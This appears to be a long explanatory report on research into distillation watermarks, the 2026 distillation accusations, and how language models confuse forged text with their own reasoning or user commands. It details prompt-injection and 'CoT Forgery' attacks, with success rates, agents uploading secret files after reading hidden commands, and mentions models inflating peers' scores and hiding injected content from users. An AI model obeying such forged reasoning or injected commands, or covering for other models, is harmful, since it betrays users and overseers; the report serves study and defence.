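Testing only accuracy on short problems can also miss how badly a strong mark damages prose. In *Language Model Fingerprinting Requires Rethinking Watermark Teachers*, Hwang, Nasery and colleagues (2026) examined a related technique, in which a company distills a watermark into its own model before releasing the weights, so that it can recognize the model if someone else sells access to it. They re-created an earlier experiment that had put a strong green-list mark into a model's French. Accuracy on a French benchmark fell only from 64% to 61%, but on French creative writing, perplexity rose from 4.63 to 28.27 and the average score from an automatic judge dropped from 7.76 to 3.73. The earlier experiment missed the damage partly because the figure it reported as perplexity was a different measure.

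Even at half the boost, perplexity more than doubled, and at a quarter the mark was too weak to detect. Hwang and colleagues got better results by boosting only green tokens that were almost as probable as the model's top choice. Like Xu and colleagues' formula, this puts the mark where changing a word does little harm. The method suits detecting copied models because the investigator can add up faint evidence over many answers, whereas a watermark meant to identify a single essay has to be dense enough to detect there.

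### Testing through ordinary questions

Chang and colleagues, also at Meta, published a test in October 2026 that needs neither the student's weights nor its training text. The provider does the following:

1. It asks the suspected student 1,900 questions of the kind it thinks the rival copied, such as math problems.
2. It has its own model answer 512 similar questions with the real key, and again with each of 999 decoy keys that it has never used in service.
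3. For the student's answers and for each of the 1,000 sets of its own, it calculates how a small separate model would have to change to make that text more probable. The result is a gradient, a long list of numbers that together give a direction.
4. It removes from each gradient the directions that unmarked models' answers also produce, since these reflect the subject and format.
5. It ranks the 1,000 keys by how closely their directions match the student's.

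The p-value comes from the rank of the real key:

p = (1 + number of decoys that match at least as well) / 1,000

An innocent model would put the real key in first place only once in a thousand tries.

Chang and colleagues trained 1,200 students, fifty for each of 24 small models, on one teacher's marked reasoning about math. They then compared their test with the best earlier one, which counts favoured words. With the false positive rate at 0.1%, these are the shares of students that each test caught:

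| Watermark depends on | New test | Earlier test |
|---|---|---|
| One preceding token | 79% | 29% |
| Two preceding tokens | 66% | 12% |
| Three preceding tokens | 45% | 1.3% |

In the best case, a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 0.79 / 0.001, or 790. The students that the test missed were mostly those that had learned little math, so they were poor copies.

A positive result is much more informative than a negative one, because the test works only on questions close to the subject the student copied. For the watermark that depends on one preceding token, the test detected 96% of students trained on one collection of math problems when the questions came from the same collection, 3% when they were grade-school problems and none when they were about code. The test also did no better than chance when a tenth or less of a student's 1,900 training examples carried the watermark, and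 detection passed 90% only when three quarters of the examples were watermarked.

Further training can hide the mark from this test, depending on the kind of training. Chang and colleagues continued training the students on unmarked material and tested them again, this time allowing 5% false positives. The figures below are for a watermark that depends on three preceding tokens. The last column shows a test that, like the one for TextSeal, uses the student's weights and its original training text:

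| Further training | Change in math accuracy | Caught from answers | Caught from weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating general reasoning | +2.4 points | 6% | 98% |
| Imitating math solutions in several languages | +6.0 points | 21% | 100% |
| Reinforcement learning on math | +0.5 points | 100% | 100% |
| Reinforcement learning on logic puzzles | −0.2 points | 100% | 100% |

Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct results instead of having it imitate a text, barely moved the student's parameters in the direction that carried the mark. Training the student to imitate new text moved them further, and the mark almost disappeared from its answers but remained in its weights. Chang and colleagues emphasize how well the mark survives, but the first row should worry a provider more. Developers often train a model on several kinds of text in turn, and here that hid the copying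 and improved the student. Rewriting the teacher's reasoning before training the student on it also weakens the mark in the answers.

Success at small scale doesn't guarantee that the test would work on a leading company's model. The largest student had 8.2 billion parameters, and each student learned from fewer than 2,000 examples by a single teacher. A commercial model trains on far more text from many sources, so the marked share of its training text could easily be below a tenth. Only someone with the real key can run the test, so outsiders would have to trust the accuser or an auditor with access to the key.

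### The accusations of 2026

The public accusations against Chinese companies have relied on different evidence. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. DeepSeek's 150,000 is a tiny share of the total, but it is far more than the few thousand examples that improved Sander and colleagues' student model.

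Anthropic says it identified the companies from internet addresses, technical data attached to the requests and reports from other firms that had seen the same activity. Accounts linked to DeepSeek sent matching traffic at coordinated times and shared payment methods. Data attached to other requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The timing of MiniMax's requests fitted the company's published product plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, nearly half of MiniMax's traffic switched to it within 24 hours.

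None of this evidence concerns style. Anthropic's post does not compare the accused companies' models with Claude or report a watermark test, and Claude had no text watermark until August. The post describes records that would be good evidence of who collected Claude's answers, but it does not reproduce them. The records are less direct evidence of whether the companies trained on those answers, because training takes place on the companies' own computers. The totals also depend on how well Anthropic separated distillation requests from those of unrelated customers, which it says resellers mixed together.

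OpenAI made similar claims in February, when it told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to harvest its models' output, according to Just Security, a law and policy website. On September 30 it accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation, according to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026). The NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA had made similar accusations against DeepSeek, Moonshot and other Chinese companies earlier that month, according to *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* (Moon, 2026).

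China's commerce ministry called the agencies' allegations groundless and without legal basis. It described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, according to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026) in the state-run Global Times. In its post, Anthropic also calls distillation legitimate in general and says that AI companies routinely distill their own models. The two sides therefore disagree partly about what happened and partly about whether taking a competitor's output is wrong. Beijing had already accused American firms in July of training their models on Chinese examples, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026).

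The companies themselves have said less. In June, Anthropic accused people linked to Alibaba of an even larger campaign. Chen and Zhang (2026) report in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* that Alibaba did not respond to the Global Times before publication.

After American officials accused Moonshot of building its Kimi K3 model through distillation, some researchers criticized the claim, pointing to the lack of evidence or stressing the model's own technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*). Evidence that a company harvested answers in February does not establish how much those answers contributed to a model it released months later.

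### Resemblance without copying

A model trained on another model's output tends to pick up its style, so we would expect a model that copied Claude to write like it. Whether the resemblance is good evidence against an accused model depends on how often models that copied nothing also write like Claude.

A model can acquire another model's style in several ways. People post chatbot answers online, and a company that gathers web pages for training will collect some of them. Sun and colleagues note that large models already share major sources such as Wikipedia and Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages. A more direct route is to train on UltraChat, which anyone can download. The model will then acquire some of ChatGPT's habits without the company sending OpenAI a request. If two companies do this, their models will resemble each other, as Llama and Gemma did, though neither copied the other.

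Similar training can also produce similar habits. Sun and colleagues' classifier used formatting alone to identify which of four raw models had produced a text, and it was right 38.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. For the instruction-trained versions of the same models, its accuracy was 77.7%. Recognizable formatting thus comes largely from the later stage of training, in which companies teach a model to give helpful answers. If two companies reward the same kind of answer, such as a short introduction followed by bullet points, their models may well develop that format independently.

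Sun and colleagues' test with missing models gives a rough idea of how common such resemblance is. The classifier tended to attribute answers by Claude, Grok and Gemini to ChatGPT, but not those by DeepSeek. Suppose, for the sake of argument, that none of the four had copied ChatGPT. Three innocent models out of four would then resemble it most. Even if every real copy did so too, the likelihood ratio would be only

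1 / 0.75 ≈ 1.3

Resemblance also doesn't show which model learned from the other. When ChatGPT was not an option, the classifier attributed 55.9% of ChatGPT's answers to Phi-4, a later model that Microsoft had trained on a large amount of machine-written text. Someone who knew only that figure might wrongly conclude that ChatGPT had learned from Phi-4.

The decoy keys in Chang and colleagues' test rule out most of these explanations. Shared sources of human writing and similar training would make a student resemble the teacher equally under all 1,000 keys, so they can't explain a closer match under the real key. A comparison of styles has no such control, because nobody can produce 999 other versions of Claude that differ only in their writing habits.

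A watermark test doesn't show how the marked text reached the student. A few stray web pages probably wouldn't leave a detectable trace, since the test found nothing when a tenth of the training examples were marked. But a public dataset consisting mostly of Claude's answers might leave the same trace as answers the company had collected through fake accounts. Anthropic would still need its account records to distinguish the two.

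## How models mistake imitated reasoning for their own

A model tends to rely on its earlier reasoning, so an attacker who imitates that reasoning convincingly may get it to act on a conclusion it never reached. Ye and colleagues tested this with an attack they call CoT Forgery. They had another language model write a paragraph in the style of the target's reasoning, concluding that the rules allowed some forbidden request. They sent this paragraph along with the request, placing it in text that outsiders can write, such as a user's message or a web page.

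The software labels a paragraph of imitated reasoning as a user message or tool output, so a model that went by the label would have no more reason to believe the paragraph than any other claim by a stranger.

### How often forged reasoning works

Ye and colleagues attacked six OpenAI models from 2025: o4-mini, three sizes of GPT-5 and the open models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. They used the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT, a standard test of whether a model refuses, and sent one message per attack. Another model judged the answers and counted an attack as successful only if the target supplied the harmful information.

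The six models complied with 0% to 4% of the plain requests. With forged reasoning added, they complied with about 60% on average. The rate was above 80% for o4-mini and the two open models, and between 17% and 52% for the GPT-5 models, which have additional safety mechanisms.

Ye and colleagues had chosen models that they knew reasoned about safety rules before answering, so a forged paragraph about the rules would fit in well. The attack also worked, unchanged, on models not made by OpenAI. It succeeded 92% of the time on GLM-4.6, 84% on Kimi K2 and 74% on MiniMax-M2, all from Chinese companies.

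Agents, which are models that use tools to carry out a task, were also vulnerable. Ye and colleagues hid a command to upload a file of secrets in each of 100 Wikipedia articles, then asked an agent on a computer that held the file to summarize an article. With the command alone, gpt-oss-20b tried to upload the file 26% of the time and the other models at most 2%. When a paragraph of forged reasoning followed the command, the rates rose to between 56% and 70%. In one transcript, the agent uploaded the secrets even though the user had warned it about malicious commands in the article and it had noted in its real reasoning that uploading secrets was not allowed.

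### Bad arguments and plain wording

Ye and colleagues wrote forged reasoning that gave absurd grounds for accepting a request, such as the user having a lucky coin. These forgeries succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 63% for plausible ones, which suggests that the models were not weighing the forged reasoning as an argument.

A model can adopt someone else's conclusion even more directly if that person can write in the part of the input reserved for reasoning. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the researchers inserted a first-person passage there that told DeepSeek-R1 to leave Abraham Lincoln off a list, as if the model had decided this itself. DeepSeek-R1 continued in the same voice and repeated that the decision was its own. The passage had both the label and the style of the model's own reasoning, whereas an outside attacker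 normally controls only the style.

To find out how much the style mattered, Ye and colleagues had the model that wrote the forgeries reword each one "in more normal language" while keeping its content. The success rate fell from 61% to 10%, with sharp drops on all six models.

Even if rewording also made the argument less persuasive, that can't explain much of the drop, because the lucky-coin forgeries show that the quality of the argument hardly matters.

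### Looking inside the model

These results don't show whether the models mistook the forged text for their own reasoning, because a model might recognize the text as a user's and obey it anyway. To find out, Ye and colleagues built role probes, which estimate from a model's internal state which role it assigns to each token.

As a model reads a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called an activation. A probe is a simple classifier that takes this list, h, and computes a weighted sum of its numbers for each role r:

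s_r = w_r · h + b_r

Training sets the weights w_r and the constant b_r for each role r. Softmax then turns the sums into probabilities, as it does in the classifiers that identify models. A token's reasoning score, which Ye and colleagues call "CoTness", is the probability of the reasoning role, and its user score is the probability of the user role.

Ye and colleagues trained the probe on 250 passages of web text that were not conversations. They put each passage under each of five labels (system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool), which gave them 1,250 training texts. In an ordinary conversation, the text under the reasoning label also sounds like reasoning, so a probe trained on conversations could learn to detect phrases such as "The user wants" rather than any effect of the label.

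Suppose one of these passages is an advertisement for a barbecue class. Its words are identical in all five copies, so a probe that relied on them would be right one time in five. To do better, the probe has to detect a trace that the label leaves in the activations of the words after it. Ye and colleagues also excluded the labels' own activations and controlled for position so that the probe could not rely on a word's distance from the start.

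They then applied the probe to a conversation about growing tomatoes, in which gpt-oss-20b had reasoned before each answer. With the correct labels, the model's reasoning had an average reasoning score of 85%, compared with 3% for the user's messages and 5% for the model's answers. The reasoning still scored 83% when they deleted all the labels, and 85% when they put the whole conversation under the user label. In the last case, its user score was only 2%.

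The probe had learned to detect only the trace of a label, yet it detected the trace of the reasoning label in text without that label. The style of the text must therefore have produced the same trace. When style and label disagreed, style almost completely determined the score.

This was one conversation on one model. For a broader check, Ye and colleagues took messages that people had written in 200 real conversations and relabelled them as tool output. This is the situation of an agent that reads a command hidden in a web page. The table gives the average user scores:

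| Model | Under the user label | Under the tool label |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% |

The label lowered the score by only 3 to 12 points. If the label decided the role, the last column would be close to zero.

The four models have between 20 and 120 billion parameters, and nobody has published the same test on a larger one. The broader check covered only user messages and answers, not reasoning. Ye and colleagues note that a simple probe separates reasoning from other roles less clearly in most models than in gpt-oss-20b. The internal evidence for forged reasoning therefore comes mainly from one model, although the behavioural evidence comes from nine.

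### Forgeries that outscore real reasoning

On gpt-oss-20b, the forged paragraphs in the StrongREJECT attacks had an average reasoning score of 79%, compared with 68% for the model's real reasoning in the same conversations. Ye and colleagues suggest that the forgeries score higher because they pack in the typical features of reasoning more densely. Similarly, text with a forged watermark can carry more of the mark than genuine text. An exaggerated imitation can therefore work better than a faithful one, and a filter that rejected text for not sounding enough like reasoning would reject real reasoning before the forgeries.

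After rewording, the forgeries' average reasoning score fell to 29%, and their user score rose from 3% to 63%. Ye and colleagues also changed single features of the style and measured the effect:

| What the rewording changed | Reasoning score | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 79% | 61% |
| The pronouns "we" and "us" | 75% | 58% |
| The most typical phrase, "The user" | 65% | 42% |
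| The five most typical phrases | 60% | 42% |
| The clipped, fragmentary sentences | 42% | 26% |
| All of the style | 20% | 10% |

Sentence structure mattered most, but replacing a single phrase still lowered the attacker's score by 19 points. The order of the rows is probably more reliable than the exact figures. Ye and colleagues present the figures as results for gpt-oss-20b, but elsewhere they report a success rate above 80% for the unaltered forgeries on that model and a score of 29% after full rewording.

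They also sorted all 626 attacks, half of them reworded, by reasoning score. The attacks with the lowest scores succeeded 9% of the time, and those with the highest succeeded 90% of the time. The probe needs only the input to compute the score, so it can predict whether an attack will succeed before the model writes anything.

### Whether the confusion causes the compliance

A score can predict whether an attack succeeds without measuring what makes it succeed. Suppose every original forgery scores high and 85% succeed, while every reworded forgery scores low and 10% succeed. Success would then rise steeply with the score, even if the score only indicated which version the model had received.

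Mogford raised this objection in *role confusion sounding like the cause is indistinguishable*, after repeating the main experiments on gpt-oss-20b with one consumer graphics card. The results went in the same direction as the originals, but among forgeries in the same style, the score no longer predicted which ones would succeed. Mogford compares the probe to a thermometer, which can show that a person is ill, though cooling the thermometer doesn't cure them.

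One of the original authors replied that scores for forgeries in the same style probably vary too little to show a relationship. The author also conceded that rewording changes many things at once, which makes this experiment harder to interpret than the later one on user commands.

Mogford tested Ye and colleagues' explanation with steering, which changes the model's activations but not the text. Steering towards or away from "reasoning" hardly affected how often the model complied with 16 harmful requests. But steering along a direction built from the difference between successful and refused attacks also had little effect. This suggests the method couldn't change the model's behaviour, so the first result doesn't count against the explanation.

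A stronger intervention replaced the model's internal representation of a forgery with that of the reworded version. This cut the success rate from 75% to 25%, but a random change of the same size lowered it just as much. We therefore know that the style of forged reasoning causes compliance, but not that it does so through the signal the probe measures.

### Claiming to be the user

The evidence is better for commands that models mistake for the user's. Users don't share one writing style that an attacker could copy or a researcher could remove, so Ye and colleagues varied what the surrounding text, or frame, claimed about the command's source. They hid the same command in web pages inside 212 frames. Some frames stated in plain words who was speaking, others copied another model's message format, and a control group gave no indication of the source.

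Of the frames, 24% attributed the command to the user, and these made up all of the top 5% by user score. So text that simply claimed to come from the user had much the same effect inside the model as the real user label.

In 1,000 attempts on gpt-oss-20b, the agent obeyed the command 2% of the time in the group with the lowest user scores and 70% in the group with the highest. Because the command never changed, its content cannot explain the difference. The score also mattered when the claimed role stayed the same. Ye and colleagues estimate that a ten-point increase in the score was associated with about 1.8 times the odds of success.

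The reply to Mogford argues that this experiment does establish a cause. The score comes before the agent's compliance, so compliance cannot have influenced it. A hidden third factor would have to respond to both real labels and false claims about the source, and also make the agent more likely to comply. The reply argues that any realistic factor with all these properties would be the model's perception of the role, or a part of it.

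A direct intervention supports this. *steering role confusion*, a project from a July 2026 training cohort, compared gpt-oss-20b's activations for the same command framed as coming from the user and as coming from a tool. The researchers then added the average difference to the activations of tool-framed commands. The commands' success rate rose from almost zero to nearly 80% as the researchers increased the strength of the addition, with 50 attempts at each strength. Subtracting the difference from user-framed commands lowered their success rate to almost zero. Random changes, used as a control, did not have this effect.

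The text stayed the same throughout, so the internal signal must have changed what the agent did. The project did not try this with reasoning, because nobody has yet isolated a clean internal signal for reasoning style.

### Injected thoughts in agents

Illendula, Livingston and colleagues (November 2026) attribute a larger role to labels than Ye and colleagues do. In *I Think, Therefore I Attack*, they tested thought injection, their term for outside text that imitates a model's reasoning. They wrapped some of the injected passages in typed copies of the labels that mark reasoning and left others unwrapped.

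The first tests used short, generic passages that did not copy any particular model's style. Three open models had access to 150 invented customer records and were told not to reveal them. They refused every plain request for the records, but revealed protected data in about 10% of 6,000 runs when the request included an injected passage. The typed labels raised the rate from 3.8% to 13.4% on GLM-5.3-Flash and from 9.8% to 13.5% on Qwen3.8-27B, but made no clear difference on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. In about a fifth of the leaks, the data appeared only in the model's reasoning, where a filter that checks final answers would miss it.

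Illendula and colleagues then tested agents built on two other large open models, MiniMax-M2.5 and GLM-5.2. On an isolated test network, they asked each agent to summarize a business document. The document contained hidden instructions either to give an outsider access to secrets on the machine or to plant a weakness in a software project.

They wrote the hidden text in three ways. For the version in the model's own voice, they asked the model openly to do the task and copied the reasoning it produced. They also used the other model's reasoning about the same task, and an ordinary set of instructions such as a user might write. Each combination got 50 runs, and a run counted as a success only if the agent finished the harmful task. In each cell of the table, the rate with typed labels comes first and the rate without them second:

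| Style of the hidden text | MiniMax, secrets | MiniMax, software | GLM, secrets | GLM, software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax's reasoning | 42% / 8% | 50% / 10% | 0% / 0% | 2% / 0% |
| GLM's reasoning | 20% / 6% | 14% / 2% | 16% / 2% | 0% / 0% |
| User's instructions | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

With labels, text in the target's own voice succeeded in 54 of 200 runs, and text in the other model's voice succeeded in 18. Without labels, text in the target's own voice succeeded in only 10. Style alone therefore had little effect here, although Ye and colleagues' unlabeled forgeries worked on most of the models they tested.

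The two sets of results are compatible if a model combines several cues. In Ye and colleagues' probe experiments, the style pointed to one role and the real label to another, and the style had more influence. Illendula and colleagues' typed labels pointed to the same role as the style and strengthened its effect. But the models and tasks also differed, and Ye and colleagues counted an attempted upload as a success, which is a less demanding standard than finishing a task. The comparison can't show which of these differences mattered.

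The table also doesn't measure the effect of style as cleanly as the rewording experiment did. Text in the target's own style also contained the target's own plan for the task, which may have suited the target better than another model's plan. Illendula and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest separating style from plan in future tests.

User-style text failed completely, which seems to conflict with the 70% success rate in Ye and colleagues' role-claim experiment. That experiment used only gpt-oss-20b, the one model that often obeyed an ordinary hidden command. Other models may be much harder to fool with a claim to be the user.

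Imitated reasoning was also harder for the user to notice. When the hidden text had labels and used the target's own voice, the agent's final answer failed to mention it in 68% to 100% of runs, depending on the model and task, compared with at most 18% when the text was in user style. These figures include runs where the attack failed, so an agent often resisted the injected reasoning without telling the user that the document contained it.

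### Whether a distinctive style is to blame

The reasoning style of OpenAI's 2025 models was arguably a security weakness. Ye and colleagues describe it as very distinct, with terse syntax, particular words and frequent discussion of safety rules. They think it probably came from training the models to reason about those rules. The style gave a forger many features to copy, and forgeries without them mostly failed.

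These results don't show that a model with plainer reasoning would be safer. The rewording made the forgeries plainer but left the target's own reasoning as it was, so they no longer matched. If the target also reasoned in ordinary prose, a forger could write ordinary prose too, and many innocent web pages might resemble the model's reasoning. To test this, researchers would have to train otherwise similar models to reason in more and less distinctive styles and then attack each with forgeries made for it, which none of these studies did.

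A model's reasoning style can be distinctive because it differs from other models' reasoning, or because it differs from what users and web pages contain. Ye and colleagues' attack relied mostly on the second difference. They found that the reasoning styles of several model families had become so similar that one set of samples was enough to forge most of them. Making every company's models reason alike would not have stopped this attack, and would have made the forgery somewhat easier.

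In Illendula and colleagues' study, GLM's reasoning had some success against MiniMax, but MiniMax's had almost none against GLM. A distinctive reasoning style may therefore protect a model against forgeries made for another model. It offers less protection against someone who knows which model is running and can collect samples of its reasoning. Such samples are easy to collect from open models.

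A model can also mistake the source of text in roles with no style to imitate. Users have no uniform style, yet text that simply claimed to be from the user misled gpt-oss-20b. For system messages, the model relied on position. Unlabelled text at the beginning of the input had a system score close to 100%, whereas a real, correctly labelled system message placed 100 tokens in scored about 5%. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that some newer models are fooled more by misleading content and others by imitated message boundaries. Giving a model a bland style would therefore remove only one of the cues that can mislead it.

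### Models that distrust what sounds foreign

The success rates for forged reasoning come from models of late 2025. Ye and colleagues report that the leading closed models mostly resisted the attack by mid-2026, but give no new success rates. They say the models seem to have learned to distrust reasoning that does not sound like their own, a form of self-recognition, rather than to rely on the label.

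This kind of defence still judges the source by style, so a closer imitation should be more likely to get through. Ye and colleagues also argue that the defence has drawbacks even when it works. A model that can't tell from the label which reasoning is its own has to treat all of it as suspect. It then spends effort rechecking conclusions it has already reached, and may depart from them. Its reasoning would therefore be a less reliable guide for people who read it to learn what the model is about to do. Ye and colleagues did not measure these drawbacks, so we don't know how large they are in current models.

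A model that distrusted foreign-sounding text could still confuse roles in other ways. Ye and colleagues point to a known fault in Claude, which sometimes writes something in its own answer that sounds like a user's command and then treats it as a real instruction in later turns. An agent that has to ask permission before a risky step could end up granting the permission itself. Because Claude wrote the text, its style would not arouse suspicion.

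## How models recognize their own writing

A model can give less weight to reasoning that doesn't sound like its own only if it can tell its own writing from others'. Researchers have looked for this ability in how a model continues a text, how it answers when asked who wrote a passage, and how it scores other models' work.

### Certainty as a sign of recognition

G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured how certain a model is about the next token after reading different texts. They used entropy, −Σ p log p over all possible next tokens, which is higher when the model is less certain. With natural logarithms, entropy is measured in nats. A model that gives two words a 50% chance each has an entropy of 0.69 nats. If it gives one word 99% and the other 1%, the entropy is 0.06 nats.

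Five models with 27 to 72 billion parameters, including Llama, Qwen and Gemma, answered the same 20 questions, such as how vaccines work. Each model then read all five sets of answers as if it had written them. Each model's average entropy, a measure of its uncertainty about the next token, was lowest on its own answers. If the differences came only from some answers being easier to predict, all five models would have had their lowest entropy on the same set.

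The effect was essentially absent in models with around 2 billion parameters and largest in those with around 70 billion. At that larger size, a model's entropy was 0.1 to 0.4 nats lower on its own text than on other models' text.

It also depends on training. G. and Lindsey tested OLMo-3, an open model whose developers have released a copy from each stage of its training:

| Latest training stage | Text labelled as the model's answer | Text labelled as the user's, or not at all |
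|---|---|---|
| Raw model | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Imitating sample answers | More certain on its own text | Less certain on its own text |
| Learning from pairs of better and worse answers | More certain on its own text | More certain on its own text |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | Gap widens | Gap widens most |

The model therefore needed the right label to show the effect after the first stage, but not after the second. Neither stage trains the model on text it has just written, so it was surprising that they were enough to produce the effect.

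Surprise partly explains how models recognize their own writing. It is measured as −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that comes next. A model's own text contains few tokens to which it gave a low probability. G. and Lindsey added single tokens of varying probability to a text and found that unlikely ones made the model's next prediction less certain (higher in entropy). Strengthening the model's internal signal for surprise had the same effect. A model could therefore become more certain on its own text without representing who wrote it. A good imitation might produce the same certainty, but G. and Lindsey did not test deliberate imitations.

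Style is only part of the explanation. G. and Lindsey took the words "Haggis is" from Llama's own answer to a request to describe haggis. When they inserted those words at the start of its answer to a request to think of a food, its later entropy was higher than when the words followed the original request. Llama tends to choose a food before it writes anything, so the inserted opening probably conflicted with its choice.

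### Asking the model directly

G. and Lindsey also had Llama answer such a request, then asked it whether someone had inserted the beginning of its answer. As a model processes text, it stores internal results for each token and uses them later. After Llama had finished an answer that began with inserted text about haggis, the researchers replaced its stored results for "Think of a food" with those for "Describe haggis", without changing the text of the conversation.

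Before the replacement, Llama gave a probability of 56% to 99% that the opening was inserted, depending on which of five topics was used. Afterwards, the probability was below 1% for four topics and 16% for the fifth. The reverse manipulation made Llama label answers it had written freely as not its own. Llama evidently judged whether an answer was its own by comparing it with what the stored results suggested it would write.

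The researchers tested whether the surprise signal also drove these verdicts by applying only the part of the change that affected the model's signals for surprise and entropy. This left the verdict the same, while applying only the rest of the change reversed it completely. Llama therefore uses one mechanism to react to unfamiliar text and another, which acts just before it answers, when someone asks about the text's origin. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise reports that models compare their output with their earlier intentions.

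Checking text against a model's stored intentions might resist imitation better than checking its style, because a forger can copy the model's phrasing more easily than its intentions. But the check can work only when the inserted text departs from something the model had planned. G. and Lindsey tested it on one older model with simple prompts.

Other work suggests that a model's judgment about whether it wrote a text can also change while the text stays the same. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which Ackerman and a colleague found a "self-recognition" direction in a small Llama model's activations. By adding or subtracting this direction, they could make the model claim or deny having written almost any text.

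### Passages inserted into a model's answers

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested how well models notice when someone else has written part of their side of a conversation. They used harmless choices, such as between independent and blockbuster games, and kept only questions that a model answered the same way in seven different wordings. They then inserted a passage arguing for the other answer, either as the start of the model's reasoning, the start of its reply or a complete earlier reply, and asked the model whether it had written all of its side.

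Claude Opus 4.5 flagged 9% to 35% of the inserted passages as not its own, depending on where they appeared, and never flagged its genuine text. A flag is therefore strong evidence that the model didn't write a passage, but the lack of one is weak evidence that it did, because most of the inserted passages also went unflagged.

Opus 4.5 had written these passages itself, in separate conversations where the researchers told it which answer to argue for. It was therefore noticing a departure from its usual way of answering, not another author. When the researchers gave it five of its ordinary replies to imitate while writing the passages, it later flagged only 6% of the altered reasoning and none of the other two kinds. Imitation reduced the share of altered reasoning that Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged from 89% to 4%. This seriously weakens a defence based on style, since a forger can collect five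 ordinary replies in a minute.

Different questions produced much higher rates. Letting Opus 4.5 reason before answering helped, as did telling it which signs to look for, and under the strongest prompting it flagged 95% of altered reasoning. But 97% of its explanations for flagging altered reasoning cited an odd structure, mostly a visible tag marking the text as thinking, which Opus rarely writes when answering casual questions. The 95% is therefore poor evidence that Opus recognizes its own reasoning style.

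In a cleaner test of style, four other models reworded the inserted passages without changing the argument. Rewording made the odds of flagging a passage 4.7 times as high for Opus 4.5 and about 23 times as high for Claude Haiku 4.5, but made no difference for Gemini 3 Flash. It had almost no effect on whether Opus returned to its usual answer, which depended mainly on whether the passage argued against the model's preference.

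This second result is partly due to how returning is measured. A model that ignored every inserted passage would always be counted as returning to its usual answer after an opposing passage, and never after one it agreed with. The more informative finding is that a model can reject a passage without recognizing that the passage is not its own. On questions about ethics and seeking power, Opus returned to its usual answer after 87% of altered reasoning passages, compared with 49% on the harmless questions, but its ability to identify them fell almost to chance. It typically treated the passage as its own mistake or attributed it to a loaded question.

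Some models barely react to style. When Wang and colleagues rewrote the passages in pirate dialect, Opus 4.5 flagged 93% of them, while DeepSeek V3 flagged none of 2,076.

### False clues in longer tasks

In longer tasks, models often relied on clues that had little to do with authorship. The testing software accidentally added hidden tags to some messages by GPT-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cited the tags as evidence that it hadn't written the text. Removing them shifted Opus 4.5's answers by 24 percentage points on one set of chats.

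Success at the task also affected whether models claimed a record as their own. Gemini 2.5 Pro read a record of Claude Sonnet 4.5 fixing a software bug and claimed it, adding, "I remember the whole thinking process." Claude Opus 4.6 made the opposite mistake and denied producing nearly every bug-fixing record it saw, including most of its own successful ones.

A score that combines both kinds of error is balanced accuracy:

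(share of own work claimed + share of others' work disowned) / 2

A model that always answers that it didn't write the text scores 50%, the same as guessing. Opus 4.6 scored 54% with the basic question and 86% when the question explained how text can be inserted and what to look for. Its low score on the basic question was therefore mostly due to the question, not to a lack of information in the text.

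Models rarely mention possible tampering unless asked about it. Wang and colleagues inserted a passage about a programming tool into a conversation about a Holocaust denier. Claude Sonnet 4 answered 100% when asked how likely it was that someone had inserted the passage, but ignored the passage when asked only to continue the conversation. In a test of 14 models, each mentioned possible tampering in fewer than 1% of its continuations.

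### Identity cues in anonymous text

Naming the author of a text is harder than noticing something odd in a conversation. *Know Thyself?* (2025) asked ten models which of the ten had written a passage, and their accuracy was close to the 10% expected from guessing. Many also did badly when they only had to say whether a text was theirs.

A newer model did much better on a narrower task. In *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?*, Dietrich (2026) studied a system in which several models analyse political statements. The system hides the models' names because earlier research had found that models sometimes protect one another, for example by inflating scores. Dietrich gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the anonymous analyses and asked which of four models had written each one. Without examples, it was right 70% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. After seeing forty labelled analyses, it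 was right 99.6% of the time.

Some clues were obvious. GPT-5.2 kept using the phrase "not verifiable as stated", and Gemini sometimes mentioned that Google had trained it. Such clues remain in the text even when the prompt hides the model's name.

Dietrich takes Claude's 79% accuracy on its own analyses as tentative evidence of self-recognition, because Claude did worse on GPT's and Mistral's. But Claude identified 97% of Gemini's, so it may just be good at telling models apart. Dietrich also did not test whether the models in the system treated an author differently after recognizing it. Paraphrasing every analysis before another model reads it would hide more of the clues to its author, but might change the meaning. A trained classifier can also still identify the author of some paraphrased text.

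### Models that judge their own work

Companies and researchers often use a model as a judge to score models' answers. A judge that recognizes its own writing may favour it, which is called self-preference. But a judge that picks its own answer isn't necessarily biased, because that answer may be better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares the judge's scores with independent judgments of quality.

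Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, point out another problem. A judge tends to see its own wrong answers on questions it finds hard, where it may also choose badly between two strangers' answers. They therefore measured

excess = P(judge picks its own worse answer) − P(judge picks another model's worse answer)

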